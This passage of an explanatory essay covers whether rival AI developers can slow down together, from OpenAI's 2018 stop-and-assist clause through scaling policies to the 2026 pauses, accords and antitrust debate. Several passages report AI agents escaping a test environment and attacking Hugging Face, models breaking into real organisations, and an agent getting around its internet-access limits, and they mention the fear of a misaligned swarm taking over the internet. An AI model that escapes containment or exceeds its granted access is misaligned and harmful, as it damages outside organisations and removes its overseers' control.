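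| OpenAI's testing times, 2024–25 | Shorter tests | GPT-4o's launch just before Google's conference | Automation and more frequent releases | Moderate |

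## Can rival developers slow down together or compete on safety?

Frontier developers have readily copied one another's safety policies but have never made a binding agreement to slow down. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work and said that the whole industry should slow down, but each company decided alone what to stop and when to start again.

### The stop-and-assist clause

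In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

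OpenAI alone would decide, with poor information, whether a rival met these conditions. To estimate a rival's chance of success, it would have to know what the rival was training in secret. Its leaders couldn't reliably forecast their own progress, as Sutskever's predictions about robotics show. No agreed test existed for whether a project was value-aligned. The most likely candidate in 2018 was DeepMind, and the founders of OpenAI had started it because they did not trust DeepMind's owner.

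OpenAI did not explain what assistance would involve. It could have lent researchers, handed over its models or merged with the other project. After 2019 any of these would have affected Microsoft, which paid for OpenAI's computers and could veto a merger. Microsoft had invested largely because it was behind Google, so it would probably not have welcomed a decision to help Google finish first.

In the next part of the Charter, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because it thought advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter therefore gave OpenAI a reason to keep racing until a rival met the conditions. A rival also had no way to claim the promised help, so DeepMind could not count on it when deciding how fast to go.

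In February 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI never announced that a rival had met the conditions. In April 2026 it published new principles that omitted the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman had written that month that the answer to AGI's corrupting power was to share the technology broadly, so that nobody would have "the ring". By then Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI or passed it, so a rival could more plausibly have met the conditions than at any time since 2018. No public evidence shows that OpenAI dropped the promise for this reason.

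### What cooperation requires

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by two OpenAI researchers and a legal scholar, examines why such promises are hard to keep. It identifies five conditions that make competing companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Google and OpenAI met few of these conditions after ChatGPT's release.

| Condition | Meaning | Google and OpenAI in early 2023 |
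|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to be careful | Weak: OpenAI's founders had distrusted Google from the start |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | Moderate: both needed time to reduce invented facts |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it alone is careful | Absent: Google feared for its search business, and OpenAI needed revenue |
| Low advantage | A company gains little if it alone is careless | Absent: ChatGPT had just shown how much an early release could gain |
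| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both are careless | Weak: Bard's error cost Google money and OpenAI nothing |

The five conditions fit into one inequality. Let A be what a company gets if both are careful, B if it alone is careful, C if it alone is careless, and D if both are careless. If p is the probability that the other company will be careful, being careful is the better choice when

pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D

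Suppose A is 8, B is 0, C is 6 and D is 3. The company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful too. If B rises to 2, because a careful company now loses less when its rival cheats, the threshold falls to 33%. Reducing that loss can therefore make up for a lack of trust. But if C is larger than A and D is larger than B, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust makes no difference. OpenAI may have been in that position in early 2023, when the first popular chatbot was proving valuable.

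Askell and her co-authors recommended correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. They also warned against caring too much about relative gains. This advice helps when the companies have misjudged their situation, but Google was largely right to see ChatGPT as a threat.

### The attempts of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. They included Stuart Russell and Musk, who started xAI the same month. No frontier developer announced a pause.

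Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so a six-month pause might not have set it back much. A pause could have hurt Google more, because Google would have been free to catch up with GPT-4 but not to pass it, while OpenAI kept its users.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He thought studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about technical research but a weaker one about oversight, because the signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause also wanted laboratories to use the time to develop shared safety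 rules and outside audits, and Amodei was asking for much the same thing three years later. Anthropic was also trying to raise billions of dollars for a more powerful model when the letter appeared.

The developers agreed to less demanding measures that summer. In July, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Five days later those four founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September.

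| Attempt | What the participants undertook to do | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing; the signatories asked laboratories to pause | Six months, but no laboratory agreed |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and report capabilities and limits | None |
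| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Fund research, develop good practice, and share knowledge with governments and one another | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities as they grew and match its safeguards to the results | A pause if the safeguards were not ready |

The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available. They set no minimum length for testing, so a company could give outside experts a few days with a model and say it had kept its word. The Frontier Model Forum had no power to discipline its members.

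Anthropic's policy was the only one of the four that committed a developer to stop. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model reached a level for which Anthropic had not prepared the safeguards, the company would stop training more powerful models until they were ready. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close.

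### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which other laboratories would adopt similar policies and competition would then reward whoever solved safety problems first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this works. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

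The idea had some early success. OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of their own. Anthropic's version came first and the later ones resemble it, but governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit.

The developers then added similar exceptions. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on what others did. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and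 judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's exception has a reasonable basis, because strict safeguards on its model protect the public less if anyone can already use a competitor's dangerous model. But a second dangerous model can still add to the harm, particularly if it is cheaper or better known than the first. Each developer also judges for itself whether its rivals have been careless enough to justify an exception, and it will make that judgement when it is losing customers to them.

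In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, because a developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. But it also removed the protection in a close race, where it would have mattered most. Competition had been most successful at spreading practices that put a developer at little disadvantage when its rivals ignored them.

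Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly that Anthropic has to build leading models to have much influence on its rivals, and that this pushes them to go faster as well as to be more careful. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks the overall effect has been good. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think the added caution justifies the added speed. They disagree mainly about how much safety the copied practices add, which nobody has measured.

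### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them eventually signed. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, who had led the scaling-law research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. The statement said that their employers might be close to automating AI research and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to stop.

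The same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real organisations during tests, stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

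In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement. Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea, but the body did not yet exist.

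Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He thought that AI was now speeding up its own development, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He proposed a plan with three parts:

- each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees;
- developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress;
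- democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first part regardless of what its rivals did. Altman agreed within hours that frontier development needed pacing, and ANI reported that he also promised to admit evaluators. Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction too. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the four biggest laboratories setting aside years of feuds in nine hours. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

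Zuckerberg's position has some support, because the largest sacrifices that followed were decisions companies made on their own. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI was reacting to faults in its own systems, and a company with no rivals would have had the same reason to stop. Still, OpenAI held back while Anthropic was ahead of it and Google was about to release new models.

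On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes Zuckerberg calling this "a significant positive step". The accord went further than the White House commitments of 2023, which did not require board oversight or an outside audit of a company's controls. But the companies accepted no limit on how fast they could train, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

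Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" for their board committees to meet by that date. The accord is still nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline risks little more than embarrassment.

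By then both leading laboratories had called for a slowdown. On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which would make up for part of the delay.

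Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The rule is meant for a future in which each model builds the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would do little to slow development.

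The same day, Altman and Brockman published a different proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safeguards improved, but would have to show that the safeguards worked before passing each threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman calling this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. One missing detail is how to measure intelligence far beyond a person's, which developers would need to know to obey the limits.

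### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Anthropic's delay shows why verification is difficult. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and the company decides what counts as safety research.

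The delay was probably real, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. How much the company gave up is less clear. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would use up half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models in November, so it was still competing for customers while it waited.

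Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could see the training schedule, the computers in use and the work staff labelled as safety research. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Its competitors will be reassured only if the evaluators can publish bad news and every laboratory gives evaluators similar access. Otherwise a company could let evaluators see one project and continue another elsewhere.

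Outside checks would affect the choice that Askell and her co-authors described. Unlike announcements by chief executives, these checks give each developer a better reason to trust the others and let it respond sooner if one of them cheats, so it would lose less.

### Competition law

Even developers that trust one another may break the law if they agree to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, restricts agreements between competitors. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on joint research offers only partial protection.

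The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

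Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. In 2014 American regulators said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says this guidance is a good model for sharing warnings about AI, but does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Such agreements would do the most to relieve competitive pressure, but the law is least clear about them. Officials have invited the laboratories to bring them specific concerns.

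Developers already face this legal risk. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown at their subscribers' expense. Google's burst of releases that autumn makes such an agreement hard to believe, but the suit could still discourage the companies from discussing one.

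A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the problem, since companies obeying it would not be making a deal with one another. It would also leave a careful company less exposed, because its rivals would face the same limit. Amodei wrote in November that universal compliance required a legal mandate. Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after his first essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

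### Those who keep going, and those who gain

Google had the least to gain from a slowdown that autumn because it was trying to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, lists four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis had endorsed slower progress in September, and on 30 November he supported British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Google may have tested its models thoroughly, so the releases don't prove it was careless. But the releases returned Google to the top of the rankings while OpenAI was holding a model back.

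Coordinating with Chinese laboratories is harder. Amodei estimates that American models are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so American companies would probably lose their lead if they alone paused for a year or two. He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement on safety. In September, the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might build some trust but does not limit either side's training.

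Some critics think the proposals are meant to protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but objected that the company winning it had so much influence over the rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay, and had raised $81.3 billion by the time he wrote the second. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, complained that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory can easily absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot.

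The strength of Sacks's objection depends on whom the rules would cover. If they applied only to companies training the most capable models, most start-ups would never have to pay for an audit, but the rules would still protect the leaders from a newcomer trying to join them, such as DeepSeek in 2024. Rules that covered every model would harm competition much more, though safety advocates answer that people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

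A general slowdown would also tend to preserve the existing order among developers, which in September suited Anthropic. That gives the company a motive but does not show that the danger is invented, since a leader can benefit from a rule that everyone needs. Other parts of Amodei's proposal count against the charge. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with a federal law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted protection would normally oppose both.
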